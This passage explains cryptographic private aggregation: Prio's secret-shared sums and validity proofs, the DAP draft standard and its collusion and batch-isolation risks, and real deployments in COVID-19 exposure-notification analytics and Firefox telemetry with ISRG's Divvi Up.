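In the Boston study, Bestavros and colleagues had deliberately trusted the most powerful computer the least. Under the state law, by contrast, BU held every employer's readable data, and the Council helped write the report instead of holding the key. The locked room and the researchers' discipline were now employers' main protection from BU.

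The change was probably easier because employers' lawyers could no longer block the project by refusing to release the data. But the data was also much less sensitive. The federal government already had it, and it contained no salaries, because the state collects only what the federal form requires and the federal government had stopped asking private employers about pay. The *2026 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report* used 1,526 forms covering about 760,000 private-sector employees, again without pay data. It did include salary bands for state and local government workers, but most of them were in the top band, $70,000 and above. The Council still relied on its voluntary study for private-sector payroll data, and employers were still submitting encrypted figures to it in 2025.

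## How do two servers add up reports that neither can read?

In the Boston study, one wrong figure could spoil a total, and nobody could look at the entries to find it. The risk was tolerable with about a hundred employers who wanted the study to succeed. A company that collects statistics from millions of phones or browsers has to expect that some users will deliberately send nonsense. *Prio*, the 2017 design by Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, adds up secret-shared reports and also rejects impossible ones, without any server reading them.

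Suppose three phones hold the answers 1, 0 and 1, and split them modulo 101 as before:

| | Answer | Share for server 1 | Share for server 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone A | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Phone B | 0 | 80 | 21 |
| Phone C | 1 | 12 | 90 |
| Total (modulo 101) | 2 | 28 | 75 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the total. The two totals, 28 and 75, add up to 103, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 101, so two phones answered "yes". The modulus has to be larger than the number of phones, because with a modulus of 101, 101 "yes" answers would produce the same result as none.

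### One phone can wreck the total

Suppose phone C sends 12 and 38, which are shares of 50. Server 2's total becomes 23, and the result is 51. That is obviously wrong for three phones, but nobody would notice 49 extra votes among a million phones. Server 2 can't detect the problem from the 38 alone. An app developer might cheat like this to make an app look popular enough for the app store's home page.

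Apple and Google were already using a method that limits such cheating. Each phone randomly flips its answer some of the time before sending it to a single server. A cheat can change the count by only one, but the method is a poor compromise between privacy and accuracy. If phones flip their answers 49% of the time, and 1% of a million phones have a certain app, there is about a one-in-three chance that the company will wrongly conclude that none do.

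### Checking a number without seeing it

*Prio* instead makes each phone prove that its secret number x is 0 or 1. This is the same as proving that x(x − 1) = 0, because no other number modulo 101 satisfies the equation. Doing many such multiplications on shares would take the servers a lot of work. But the phone has x, so it can do the multiplication itself and give the servers a way to check the result with little work.

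Phone A, whose x is 1, does this as follows:

1. It picks two random numbers, say 5 and 7. It draws a line f with height 5 at t = 0 and height x at t = 1, and a line g with height 7 at t = 0 and height x − 1 at t = 1. This gives f(t) = 5 − 4t and g(t) = 7 − 7t.
2. It multiplies them to get h(t) = 35 − 63t + 28t². At t = 1, h equals x(x − 1), which should be 0.
3. It splits the 5, the 7 and the three coefficients of h into shares, and sends these with the shares of x. Each server can work out its own shares of f and g, because drawing a line between two points takes only addition and multiplication by known numbers.
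4. The servers combine their shares of h(1) to check that it is 0. They also pick a random point, say t = 3, and check that f(3) × g(3) = h(3). Here f(3) is −7, g(3) is −14 and h(3) is 98, so phone A passes.

Phone C, with its 50, fails. The product 50 × 49 leaves a remainder of 26, so if the phone computes h honestly, h(1) is 26 and the servers reject the report. If it instead sends an h that is 0 at t = 1, that h is not the product of f and g. Two different curves of this kind can meet at two points at most, and the phone doesn't know which point the servers will pick.

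The servers still have to multiply f(3) by g(3) without revealing either. The phone helps again by sending them shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. Suppose a is 10, b is 20 and c is 99, the remainder when 200 is divided by 101. The servers reveal f(3) − a, which is 84 modulo 101, and g(3) − b, which is 67. They learn nothing about f(3) or g(3) from these differences, since a and b are random and still secret. The product is then 84 × 67 + 84b + 67a + c. The servers can compute shares of this sum because they have shares of a, b and c and know the other numbers. The sum is 98 modulo 101, which is the correct product.

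A dishonest phone could also lie about c. Phone C could make h too low by 26 at every point, so that h(1) is 0, and also make c too low by 26. The two errors would cancel at any point the servers tested. To prevent this, the servers multiply the difference between f(t) × g(t) and h(t) by t before testing it. The error from h then grows with t while the error in c stays the same, so they cancel at only one point.

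Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove that, with this correction, a false report whose check needs M multiplications gets through with probability at most (2M + 1) divided by the modulus. In the example, that is 3/101, or about 3%. For a survey of 434 yes-or-no questions and a realistic modulus of about 2¹²⁸, the probability is below 1 in 10³⁵.

The random 5 and 7 protect the phone from a malicious server, which could announce a false value for f(3) − a and work out g(3) from the other server's reply. Because g starts at a random value, g(3) reveals nothing about x. The servers must never test t = 1, because g(1) would reveal x.

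The same method can check larger numbers. To report a number from 0 to 7, a phone also sends shares of its three binary digits, and proves that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the number. For a multiple-choice question, it sends a 0 or 1 for every option and proves that exactly one of them is 1. These proofs don't show that the answer is true. If the highest speed a car can report is 200 km/h, it can't report 100,000, but it can report 90 when it was going 60.

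### Why the method is cheap

*Prio* computes only sums, but clients can prepare their data so that sums are enough for many other statistics. If each client submits x and x², the servers can compute the variance, which is the average of the squares minus the square of the average. This also reveals the average. If clients also submit a second variable y and the product xy, the servers can fit a straight line, for example to predict blood pressure from daily steps.

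Adding up reports doesn't work well for every statistic. Computing the exact median of numbers from a wide range would require reports whose length grows almost in proportion to the number of clients. If the range is small, the servers can count how many clients gave each answer and find the median from the counts.

The servers can add shares without communicating, and to check a report they exchange only a few hundred bytes, however long the report is. In most multi-party computation, the servers have to generate the random a, b and c themselves with a resource-intensive protocol, but here the client supplies them. This doesn't work when the servers have to multiply secrets from different parties, because no single client knows all the numbers. The client's part in the check makes its upload longer, by an amount that grows with the number of multiplications in the proof.

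Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested a prototype on five servers in Amazon data centres in the United States and Europe. For sums, it was 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a system using conventional proofs was 267 times slower. For the 434-question survey, each report took 26 milliseconds of computation on the client and less than 2 milliseconds on the servers.

In the simpler cases, most of the slowdown came from using several servers. In a test that fitted a formula with two variables, splitting the data reduced the servers' speed from 14,688 reports a second to 2,687, and adding the proofs reduced it only slightly more, to 2,608. With 12 variables, however, the proofs roughly halved the speed.

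### From a design to a draft standard

Two organisations running such servers together also have to agree on message formats, who contacts whom, and when to release a total. The Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP), a draft standard by Geoghegan and colleagues, specifies all three for exactly two aggregators, the servers that add up the shares. One aggregator, the leader, receives the reports and coordinates the work, and the other, the helper, assists it. The collector receives the total.

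DAP leaves the arithmetic to a companion document, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026), which specifies two methods. Prio3, a descendant of the 2017 design, handles numbers. Poplar1 finds common strings, so a browser maker could use it to learn the most visited web addresses without seeing anyone's history (Geoghegan, 2023, *An update on Divvi Up and the Distributed Aggregation Protocol*).

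With Prio3, a measurement goes through three steps:

1. **Upload.** The client fetches a public key from each aggregator, splits its measurement and encrypts one share for each. It sends both to the leader, along with the time and a random report ID.
2. **Aggregation.** The leader passes the helper's encrypted shares on. The aggregators check the proofs in one exchange of messages, and each adds its shares of the valid reports to a running total.
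3. **Collection.** The collector asks the leader for a result. Each aggregator encrypts its total for the collector, which decrypts both and adds them up, as with the 28 and 75 above. The leader delivers the helper's total but cannot read it.

The helper never receives uploads directly and needs less storage and computing power than the leader. This probably makes it easier to find an independent organisation to run it. The Boston project could not use a two-server design because the Council was unable to run a server.

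Several rules stop the collector from learning too much from the totals. Each measurement task has a minimum batch size, the smallest number of reports that may go into one total. Both aggregators enforce it, and the helper withholds its total if its own count is too low. Geoghegan and colleagues don't recommend a number, because it depends on the data and on whether the aggregators add noise. The client's encryption ties its shares to the task's settings, including the minimum. If the leader gives the helper a smaller minimum than the client used, the helper can't decrypt the share.

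The collector can also collect each batch only once. Otherwise, if a total rose from 2 to 3 after one late report arrived, the collector would know that the late answer was "yes".

Repeated reports are dangerous for a similar reason. Someone who submitted 100 copies of one person's report would get a total of either 0 or 100, and so learn that person's answer. Each aggregator therefore stores the IDs of the reports it has counted and rejects any repeats. It must also reject any report so old that it has deleted the records needed for this check. Before releasing a total, the helper compares its number of reports and a checksum of their IDs with the leader's, to check that both counted the same reports.

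DAP is not yet a finished standard. Its latest version, draft 20, is dated 21 October 2026. The working group responsible for it at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has reached consensus on the draft. It still needs a revision to address an issue from the group's final review, and it is held up by a document it refers to. The group had planned to submit it for publication by December 2023. Drafts are not generally compatible with one another. A server running only draft 20 cannot open a report encrypted under draft 19, so the client's supplier and both server operators have to coordinate their upgrades.

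### What one dishonest aggregator can do

A dishonest aggregator can change the total by any amount. If the helper in the example sends a total of 80 instead of 75, the collector gets 7 instead of 2 and can't tell from the two totals that anything is wrong. The checksum doesn't help, because it covers only which reports the aggregators counted. A dishonest aggregator can also leave reports out, make valid ones fail the check or refuse to produce a result.

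*Prio* accepts this weakness to protect privacy. If one server could produce the correct total while the other was offline, it could also compute the "total" of a single person's report. More generally, a system with s servers that gives correct results when k of them fail can protect privacy against at most s − k − 1 colluding servers. With two servers and k = 1, that limit is zero, so reports would not be private from even a single server.

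A dishonest aggregator cannot read a report from its own share alone. But the leader also holds the helper's share in encrypted form, much as BU held the Council's encrypted masks in Boston. DAP's default encryption relies on X25519, which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. A leader that had kept old reports might then be able to read them without the helper's cooperation.

A dishonest leader may be able to use the fake reports described earlier to expose one person's answer through the totals, without reading any shares. If the minimum batch size is 100, it can batch one real phone's report with 99 fake ones that all contain 0, so the total equals that phone's answer. The leader can't decrypt the total, so it also has to be the collector, work with the collector or wait for the result to become public. DAP's formal guarantee still holds, because the guarantee is only that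 an attacker learns nothing about honest clients beyond the total.

An outsider who controls the network could do something similar even if both aggregators were honest, by blocking the reports from all but one genuine phone and sending their own instead.

Geoghegan and colleagues suggest several defences. Clients could include a token in each report so that the helper can check for itself that the reports come from enough different clients. This is optional because an app that works without a login has no obvious way to issue such tokens. A proxy between the clients and the leader could hide the clients' internet addresses, making it harder for a leader that isolated a report to find out whose it was. The aggregators could also add noise to their totals.

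The aggregators must also carefully choose the secret key that determines their random checks. A client that knew the key could forge a proof, and an aggregator that chose the key after seeing a report might be able to make the check leak the answer. The draft therefore recommends fixing the key before clients create any reports.

None of these measures prevents the two operators from combining their shares. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggested several ways to choose operators. An app store could run one server and the app's developer the other, or a company could bring in an auditor or a non-profit such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A multinational could put its servers in different countries, so that police who seized one could not read the reports. They also proposed that a single company could run all the servers, which would protect users from a hacker who broke into only some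 of them, but not from the company itself.

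## Who ran the servers for COVID-19 exposure-notification analytics?

In 2020 Apple and Google needed to find two non-colluding server operators quickly. Their Exposure Notifications system let phones warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. Phones exchanged random codes over Bluetooth. If a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, their phone uploaded the keys used to generate its codes, and other phones downloaded the keys and looked for matches. Matching happened only on the phones, so neither the companies nor the health authorities learned who had received a warning.

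The health authorities didn't learn how many people had received an exposure warning. Each authority had to decide how close and how long an encounter must be to trigger a warning, and it had no way to tell if it had chosen well. Seth's Google slides, *Deploying Cryptography in Practice*, list what the authorities wanted to know, such as how many of the people warned later reported a positive test. Some countries with their own apps collected individual records without names, according to *Automated Exposure Notification for COVID-19* (Rivest, Schiefelbein and colleagues, 2023). Apple and Google used *Prio* instead, so that the authorities would get totals and nobody would get individual records.

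### The path of one report

Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification Privacy-preserving Analytics (ENPA)* (2021) describes the system used in the United States. The Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a non-profit, ran one of the two aggregators, and the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of the government's National Institutes of Health, ran the other.

Suppose a phone has shown its owner a warning of severity 3 on a scale of 1 to 4. In an example from Seth, the phone records this as the five bits 0, 0, 0, 1, 0. The first bit would be 1 if there had been no warning. The phone then adds noise by flipping each bit with a probability of about 1 in 2,982, so roughly one report in 600 contains an error.

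Next the phone splits each bit into two additive shares, one for ISRG and one for NCI. ISRG's shares are all random, so the phone sends only a short seed that ISRG's server uses to regenerate them. The phone also adds a proof that every bit is 0 or 1. The proof can't require exactly one 1, because the noise leaves some honest reports with two or none. The phone then encrypts each server's part with that server's public key.

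The phone sends both parts of its report to an ingestion server, which Apple runs for iPhones and Google runs for Android phones. The server checks an attestation, cryptographic evidence that the report comes from a genuine device, which makes it harder for an outsider to flood the system with fake reports. The server then removes the phone's internet address and the exact time, gives the report a random ID, and forwards each part to its aggregator in a shuffled batch. It doesn't keep the reports afterwards.

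The ingestion server also picks the random point at which the aggregators test the proof. As in the original *Prio*, the design forbids a few points that would reveal an answer. Unless the aggregators check for these points themselves, they depend on Apple and Google to avoid them.

ISRG and NCI decrypt their parts, check the proofs together and add up their shares of the valid reports. Every eight hours they send their sums to MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE discards a batch if the two aggregators didn't count the same reports. It combines the remaining sums for each day and shows the results to the state's health authority on a website.

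### How much the noise protected

Flipping one bit in 2,982 adds very little noise. If 100,000 phones report and 1,000 of them have a 1 in some position, about 33 of the 0s will flip, and the total will be around 1,033. Subtracting the expected 33 estimates the true number with a standard deviation of about 6. But someone who could read the individual reports would learn a lot, since about 97% of the 1s they saw would be genuine.

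Differential privacy measures this kind of protection with a number called ε (epsilon), and smaller values mean stronger protection. The phones' noise has an ε of 8, because each bit is about 2,981 (e⁸) times as likely to stay the same as to flip.

The protection is much stronger if everyone sees only totals, because each person's bit is then hidden among everyone else's noise. Apple and Google calculate that with 100,000 phones ε falls to about 0.83, which means one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.3. The calculation allows a 1 in 100,000 chance, called δ, that this limit doesn't hold. With a million phones, ε is below 0.19. With only 10,000, the companies could prove almost no improvement on the original ε of 8.

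With this method, users don't have to trust either aggregator to add noise. But if ISRG and NCI had combined their shares, users would have been protected only by differential privacy with an ε of 8.

Some states reported that the noise also made analysis harder when there were few cases, according to *Automated Contact Tracing Assessment*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (Schiefelbein, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2022). An error of about 6 hardly matters in a count of 1,000, but it can obscure a count of 5.

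### Five organisations and their reasons for taking part

| Organisation | Task | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and Google | Check the phones, remove identifying data and forward the shares | Which phones sent reports and when, and both shares in encrypted form |
| ISRG | Add up one set of shares | One share of each report, without the sender's address |
| NCI | Add up the other set | The other share, also without the address |
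| MITRE | Combine the sums and present the results | The totals, and the random IDs of the reports counted |

Apple and Google each handled their own users' reports because device attestation works differently on iPhones and Android phones. They designed the system so they would see neither individual answers nor totals.

In the general version of the design, the health authority runs one of the aggregators and also receives the result. This would have been awkward in the United States, where every state has its own authority. Some lacked the staff even to analyse the data, judging by comments that MITRE collected. NCI therefore ran a single server for all of them, and MITRE combined the sums, so neither aggregator saw the totals. The partners' published accounts don't explain why a cancer institute ran the server. MITRE also helped states join, held workshops for their officials, and built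 a tool for estimating the effects of changing a state's settings.

ISRG was best known for Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. ISRG's *2021 Annual Report* describes Let's Encrypt as the world's largest certificate authority. In November 2020, ISRG announced that it would also run servers for *Prio*. In the talk *ISRG and Privacy Preserving Measurement*, ISRG engineer Geoghegan (2021) points out that even a company with its own cryptographers needs an outside partner to run the other server. ISRG wanted to be that partner as a public service, much as it already provided certificates.

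Linux Foundation Public Health funded ISRG's server, according to *Supporting Pandemic Response using GAEN and ENPA*, a presentation by a MITRE employee (Hankus, 2023). The foundation supported open-source software for health authorities, and Linux Foundation Public Health (2020) lists Cisco, IBM, Tencent and VMware among its founding members.

Unlike Danisco and the Danish beet growers, ISRG and NCI had no opposing interests, but ISRG had a reputation to protect, because a certificate authority is useful only as long as browsers trust it. Perhaps more importantly, the two had little to gain from colluding. Combining their shares would have given them a long list of bits without names or addresses. To find out whether a particular person had received a warning, they would also have needed Apple or Google to record which phone sent which report.

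Users were therefore better protected than they would have been by two aggregators alone. But this extra protection also makes the system a weak test of whether such operators can be trusted to avoid colluding, since the data was of little use to them.

A state that wanted the analytics applied through its contacts at Apple and Google and signed a contract with MITRE. Users then had to opt in on their phones. Hankus describes the MITRE contract as the primary agreement on the use of the data. Neither its text nor any agreement among the five organisations seems to be public. The organisations may well have signed an agreement with each other, as the Estonian hosts did when they promised not to collude. But a user who wanted to know what bound ISRG and NCI would have found only general descriptions, such as ISRG's statement that *Prio* sends shares to processors "that do not share data with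 each other".

### Getting the right keys to the phones

As in the Boston study, the phones needed genuine keys for both aggregators, since false keys could have exposed the shares. The designers also wanted to be able to withdraw a key, and they didn't want phones to contact the aggregators directly.

One option was to use ordinary web certificates, which show that a public key belongs to a particular website. ISRG issued these by the million. However, Geoghegan (2022) explains in *Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* that web certificates are meant for connections to websites. The industry's rules don't explicitly forbid other uses, but browsers might stop trusting a certificate authority that allowed them.

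Instead, ISRG and NCI sent their public keys to a certificate authority controlled by Apple, which issued certificates for them. Phones trusted this authority for the analytics system only, and browsers generally didn't trust it at all. This avoided the problem with the industry's rules, but it meant one company vouched for the keys to both shares.

The servers used web certificates to find each other's keys. Each operator published a file, called a manifest, at a web address that the others already knew. The manifest contained the operator's public keys and the location of its online storage. Each server signed the messages it sent to the others, and the recipient checked the signature against the keys in the sender's manifest.

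The Distributed Aggregation Protocol, which ISRG later helped design, lets clients fetch the aggregators' keys over ordinary encrypted web connections. This removes the need for a special certificate authority, but clients have to contact the aggregators, which the designers of the pandemic system had wanted to avoid.

### Two clouds

ISRG's engineers also didn't want a single cloud company to host both aggregators, so they decided to run one on Amazon Web Services and the other on Google Cloud. Google, which already ran an ingestion server, therefore also hosted one aggregator.

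Supporting both clouds took a lot of extra work. The aggregator software had to run on either one, so the engineers could make only limited use of features that only one cloud offered. They also expected batches of reports to reach hundreds of megabytes, which might be too large for a normal web request, so the servers exchanged files through online storage.

A program on Amazon's cloud then needed permission to open a mailbox on Google's. To avoid sharing a password between the two deployments, the program had to exchange credentials four times. It started with an identity from the software that managed its own machines, traded this for an Amazon identity, and eventually obtained the right to act as a particular Google account. The delay was negligible because the program could reuse the result for about an hour. Geoghegan was more concerned about the setup, which required engineers to configure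 matching accounts and permissions on both clouds. A mistake could have left a security hole and undone the protection that the cryptography was supposed to provide.

The second cloud probably made the data safer overall, though it is hard to be sure. It meant that one company could no longer read everything, but it also gave the engineers more chances to make a mistake that an outsider could exploit. An outsider would still have needed to obtain both aggregators' shares.

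Testing was difficult too. A complete test required two phones to simulate an encounter, an ingestion server to receive their reports and both aggregators to process them. At least three organisations had to take part, and they had no common release process or shared calendar. If a result was wrong, the engineers could not find the fault by looking at the intermediate values, because correct and incorrect shares look equally random. They also had to build special versions of the phone software with the noise turned off so that they could predict the right answer.

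### From two billion metrics to shutdown

The first deployment began in December 2020. According to *ISRG Prio Services for Preserving Privacy in COVID-19 EN Apps* (Aas and Gran, 2021), by June 2021 the system was running in eleven states and Washington, D.C., and ISRG had processed more than two billion metrics. In December 2021, ISRG put the number at over 12 billion. That increase is consistent with the 2.1 million measurements an hour that Geoghegan had reported in November. The number of people was far smaller than the number of measurements, because each phone could report on several metrics repeatedly.

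Hankus's presentation reports 61.9 billion data points by 2023, from 16 US jurisdictions and five abroad. Exposure Notifications had reached 28 US states and territories by the time Schiefelbein and colleagues finished their work in 2022, so many of them sent warnings without using the analytics.

The system worked at a large scale, but it is less clear how much the health authorities learned from it. Hankus cites a study estimating that Washington state's app prevented 6,240 cases in its first four months, and says the study used data from the new system. Schiefelbein and colleagues wanted to know how many of the people who received a warning were infected, which they considered the most important measure of the app's performance. In many places, only a system like this one could provide that figure. But the states owned the totals and many were cautious about publishing them, so the researchers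 couldn't get enough data, although publishing the totals would not in principle have harmed users' privacy.

The US public health emergency ended on 11 May 2023, and the partners turned the system off. ISRG announces the shutdown in *prio-server*, the public archive of its aggregator code, and recommends the Distributed Aggregation Protocol as a more secure replacement. The announcement doesn't cover what happened to the aggregators' private keys or any shares they still held. By then ISRG had renamed its service Divvi Up and was developing it for other uses, with funding from Google and Facebook.

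## Who runs the second server for Firefox telemetry?

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, began testing *Prio* about two years before the pandemic system went live. Firefox routinely sends Mozilla telemetry, which is technical data about how the browser is performing. In *Testing Privacy-Preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2018), three Mozilla staff explained that users had to trust the company not to misuse this data, lose it in a breach or hand it over if compelled. They wanted a system that didn't require users to rely on Mozilla alone.

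### Both servers at Mozilla

The first trial, in autumn 2018, used Nightly, a version of Firefox for people willing to test unfinished features. Browsers split some harmless data that Mozilla was already collecting, so its engineers could compare *Prio*'s totals with the correct ones. They gathered more than three million values in six weeks. A glitch produced nonsensical totals at first, but after the engineers fixed it, the two sets matched exactly.

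Mozilla's *Next steps in privacy-preserving Telemetry with Prio* (2019) confirms that the company ran both servers in this trial. This was enough to test the arithmetic, but it did not protect users from Mozilla, which held both shares of every value. Mozilla's staff wrote that a real deployment would need a third party responsible for "keeping us honest".

A second trial in 2019 involved more sensitive data. Firefox was about to start blocking known trackers by default, using a list of rules, and Mozilla expected the trackers to look for ways around them. To detect this, it wanted to count the sites where each rule was active and the sites where an exemption had switched it off. One browser's counts could reveal which sites its user had visited, so Mozilla considered them too sensitive to collect directly from ordinary versions of Firefox. Because Mozilla was again running both servers,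 it limited the trial to pre-release versions. Only 1% of Nightly users took part, which was enough to test the software.

Mozilla was still running every server in January 2020, when Corrigan-Gibbs, one of *Prio*'s designers, described the project in a talk (*Privacy-preserving Firefox telemetry with Prio*). By then the list had about 2,500 rules, and he expected some 200 million reports a day. The two servers received very different amounts of data. One server's share took 36 bytes per number, or about 90 kilobytes for 2,500 numbers. The other server needed only a key of about 160 bytes, from which it could regenerate its share. At 200 million reports a day, those keys come to 32 gigabytes a day, which an outside organisation could handle fairly cheaply.

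### Five years to a partner

Corrigan-Gibbs wanted the two servers to belong to independent organisations, run on separate infrastructure (so not both on Amazon's cloud) and be in different countries with independent legal systems. The slides call this a "serious non-technical challenge", but give reasons for optimism. Several organisations with a mission to protect privacy seemed like possible candidates. Mozilla could also run the second server for a partner that did the same for Firefox. Mozilla hoped to sign up a partner that year. A slide asking the audience for help listed running the second server among the "big things" they could do.

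When ISRG announced its *Prio* service later in 2020, it thanked the Firefox team for sharing its experience. ISRG offered to run only one of the two servers, so subscribers had to find an operator for the other.

ISRG and Mozilla then worked with other organisations on the Distributed Aggregation Protocol (DAP). Firefox 104 included the first code for it, which sent only a dummy report, according to *Add PPM/DAP (Privacy Preserving Measurement) support*, an entry in Mozilla's public bug tracker. In October 2023, five years after the first trial, Mozilla's *Built for Privacy* (2023) announced that ISRG's service, now called Divvi Up, would run an aggregator for Firefox. The protocol was still changing, so the wait can't all be due to a lack of willing partners.

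Mozilla runs the second server. Under DAP, the leader receives the reports and the helper assists it. A settings file in Firefox labels the leader "Operated by DivviUp/ISRG" and the helper "Operated by Mozilla". *Divvi Up is providing privacy-preserving metrics for Firefox* (Pitman, 2023) explains that both servers send their totals to Mozilla, which adds them up.

This gives Mozilla the lighter of the two server jobs. It also means browsers send their reports to ISRG, so Mozilla's aggregator doesn't see the IP addresses they came from. In an April 2026 copy of the file, the leader's web address contained "dap-09", so Firefox was apparently still using draft 9 of the protocol.

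### Counting visits without collecting them

Firefox sends Mozilla data on how long pages take to load, but not which pages they are. If a popular site suddenly became much slower in Firefox, an average over the whole web wouldn't show Mozilla's engineers which site it was, though they could probably find the cause if they knew. They would also like to know how often people visit particular sites so they can decide which bugs to fix first.

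Collecting this data in readable form would give Mozilla part of each user's browsing history. Mozilla's *Data Collection* states that even Mozilla should not be able to learn which sites a user visits or what they do there. It allows a few exceptions, such as when a user reports a broken site. It also allows the use of DAP, for example to count how many users visit a page with a known compatibility problem.

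The code that counts visits works roughly as follows:

1. Mozilla sends selected browsers a list of sites, using the same system with which it tries out new features on some of its users.
2. The browser compares each page the user visits with the list. Each site on the list has a numbered position, and if there is a match, the browser records that number.
3. To make a report, the browser turns the number into a row of zeros with a single 1 in the right position. It splits the row into two shares, encrypts one for each aggregator and uploads both to ISRG. The code sets an interval of four hours between submissions.
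4. The aggregators check that each row contains exactly one 1 and add up the rows. Mozilla learns how many reports each site received.

Clearing the browsing history also deletes what the browser has recorded for these reports. Mozilla's code leaves the counting off unless an experiment turns it on, and the telemetry version of the sending code checks that the user hasn't switched telemetry off.

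Mozilla originally wrote its test measurements into the browser's code. In Firefox 121, it made them remotely configurable and added visit counting, according to Mozilla's *Remotely configure DAP tasks*. Soon afterwards, a developer opened a fresh copy of Nightly and saw a warning that the browser was trying to store 25,026 bytes in a place meant for small settings. The data was the list of sites for a visit-counting experiment. In the resulting bug report, Mozilla's *Warning*, the engineer responsible asked if the experiment could run for its few remaining weeks. The episode shows that someone outside the project could notice what Firefox was measuring.

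### Billions of reports, about $2,000 a month

Jones and Geoghegan (2026) write in *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* that Divvi Up has been in production for more than three years and has processed over 4.5 billion reports, at times more than 450 million in a week. The average over three years would be about 29 million a week. The busiest weeks had about 15 times that because a single experiment can produce a burst of reports.

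These figures cover all of Divvi Up's subscribers, and the three years can't consist entirely of live Firefox data, since Pitman still described that deployment as "in the works" in October 2023. Some reports may also have been tests, because Mozilla's code includes a function, off by default, that sends random measurements about every ten minutes to test the servers. Still, the number of reports is good evidence that two organisations can run such a system at large scale for years.

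A helper is cheap to run. Geoghegan and Jones (2026), in *Production Multi-Party Computation via DAP*, estimate that one on Amazon's cloud would cost about $2,000 a month to process 100 million reports a week, or less than $5 per million reports. About 65% of that would go to a database and its storage, 25% to computing, and 10% to data transfer and monitoring.

The estimate leaves out staff, including the engineers ISRG promised from the start to have on call around the clock. According to ISRG (2025), Divvi Up accounted for 19.2% of its spending from January to October 2025 but only 9% of its income, so donors and grants probably cover part of the cost.

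### Why a second operator was hard to find

Jones and Geoghegan think that finding an independent organisation to run the second server is the biggest barrier to using multi-party computation, ahead of protocol speed and the need for expert cryptographers. They write that this problem stopped most would-be deployments. ISRG has some reason to emphasise the problem because it offers a service that solves it, but Mozilla's trials support the claim. Mozilla had working software and sensitive data it wanted to count, and it was publicly looking for a partner, yet it still ran both servers itself more than a year after the first trial.

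Organisations are understandably reluctant to be the second operator, which has to run a reliable service but gets no useful data in return. It also has to answer legal demands, and users may blame it if something leaks. Secret shares reduce the kind of liability that put off institutions in Boston, but an organisation's lawyers first have to understand why.

A hosted service makes this easier because the same engineers can run servers for many subscribers. But it matters who runs the other server. In *Preparing for Our First Subscribers & New Funding*, Aas (2023) planned for ISRG to run the main server and find a helper for each subscriber, though subscribers could also choose their own helper or fill the role themselves. By 2026, Jones and Geoghegan described a simpler arrangement in which ISRG runs one aggregator and the subscriber runs the other.

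This solves much of the problem, because a company now needs only one willing outsider instead of two. But the company that wants the data runs the other server. If two outsiders ran the servers, both would have to misbehave before the company could read anyone's report. With Mozilla running one server, users who don't trust Mozilla depend entirely on ISRG to keep their reports private.

Mozilla argues that ISRG can be trusted because ISRG has staked its reputation on running the service faithfully, and so would refuse to cheat even if Mozilla tried to persuade it. This is plausible, since ISRG's certificates protect more than 700 million websites and a scandal over Firefox data could damage it far more than Mozilla could make up for. But ISRG has less reason to oppose Mozilla than the Danish growers' association had to oppose the sugar company. It has no browsing data of its own to protect,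 Mozilla is one of its best-known subscribers, and in 2025 a Mozilla employee sat on its board.

### One company with three roles

Mozilla supplies the browser, runs one aggregator and collects the totals, but the split still protects users. An attacker who copies everything on Mozilla's server gets only one share of each report, as does a court that orders only Mozilla to hand over its data. If Mozilla's managers changed their minds about privacy, or new owners took over, they couldn't read old reports unless ISRG had kept its shares and agreed to provide them.

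ISRG is a California nonprofit and Mozilla is also based in California, so the same court could probably order both to hand over their shares. Having operators in different countries, as Corrigan-Gibbs suggested, would give stronger protection from courts.

The split does not protect users if Mozilla alters Firefox to collect more. Firefox has to know which page a user is visiting to display it, and Mozilla could change the program to send this information directly. It could also leave the reporting code alone and change where the shares go. Firefox's settings contain the leader's web address and both aggregators' public keys. If Mozilla replaced ISRG's address and key with its own, it would receive both shares, and the browser would still appear to follow the protocol.

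Either change would leave evidence, whereas a company that collects raw data can misuse it on its own servers without anyone outside noticing. Firefox's source code is public, and anyone can compare the key in the browser with the one that ISRG's server publishes. Mozilla relies on this when it promises "verifiable guarantees" of secrecy. However, a change sent to only a few browsers would be much harder to spot than one that affects everyone, and Mozilla can change at least some settings remotely.

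Because Mozilla controls who takes part, it could in principle isolate one user's answer by sending a counting task to a single browser and filling the rest of the batch with the fake reports described earlier. ISRG might notice that most of the reports came from a few internet addresses, but Firefox's code can also send reports through a relay that hides these addresses. ISRG can also run its aggregator without knowing which sites Mozilla is counting, because the aggregator needs only the task's technical settings, such as the number of positions in each row.

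Random noise could hide the one real report. Mozilla's data rules describe such noise as part of DAP, but it is optional in the draft standard, and ISRG lists it among Divvi Up's recent enhancements. To protect users from Mozilla, the noise has to come from ISRG's server or an honest browser, because Mozilla could subtract any noise it had added. A user who worries about what Mozilla might do in future needs ISRG to add noise as well as keep its shares secret, though nothing suggests that Mozilla has tried to single anyone out.

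### Other subscribers and operators

One of Divvi Up's first users was Horizontal, which makes tools for human rights defenders. The Open Technology Fund supported both organisations, according to Divvi Up's *Bringing Privacy-respecting Telemetry to Human Rights Defenders*. Users of such tools may worry more about governments than about the developer, so who runs the second server, and in which country, matters a great deal to them. Under the plan Aas described, Horizontal could have run that server itself, chosen another operator or left the choice to ISRG.

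ISRG's 2025 annual report mentions "subscribers" in the plural and a "third-party server" that receives the other share, but it names only Mozilla as a subscriber. Jones and Geoghegan also mention "other applications" without naming them. It is therefore hard to tell how many independent pairs of operators there are. The billions of reports don't settle this, because a single large subscriber could account for nearly all of them.

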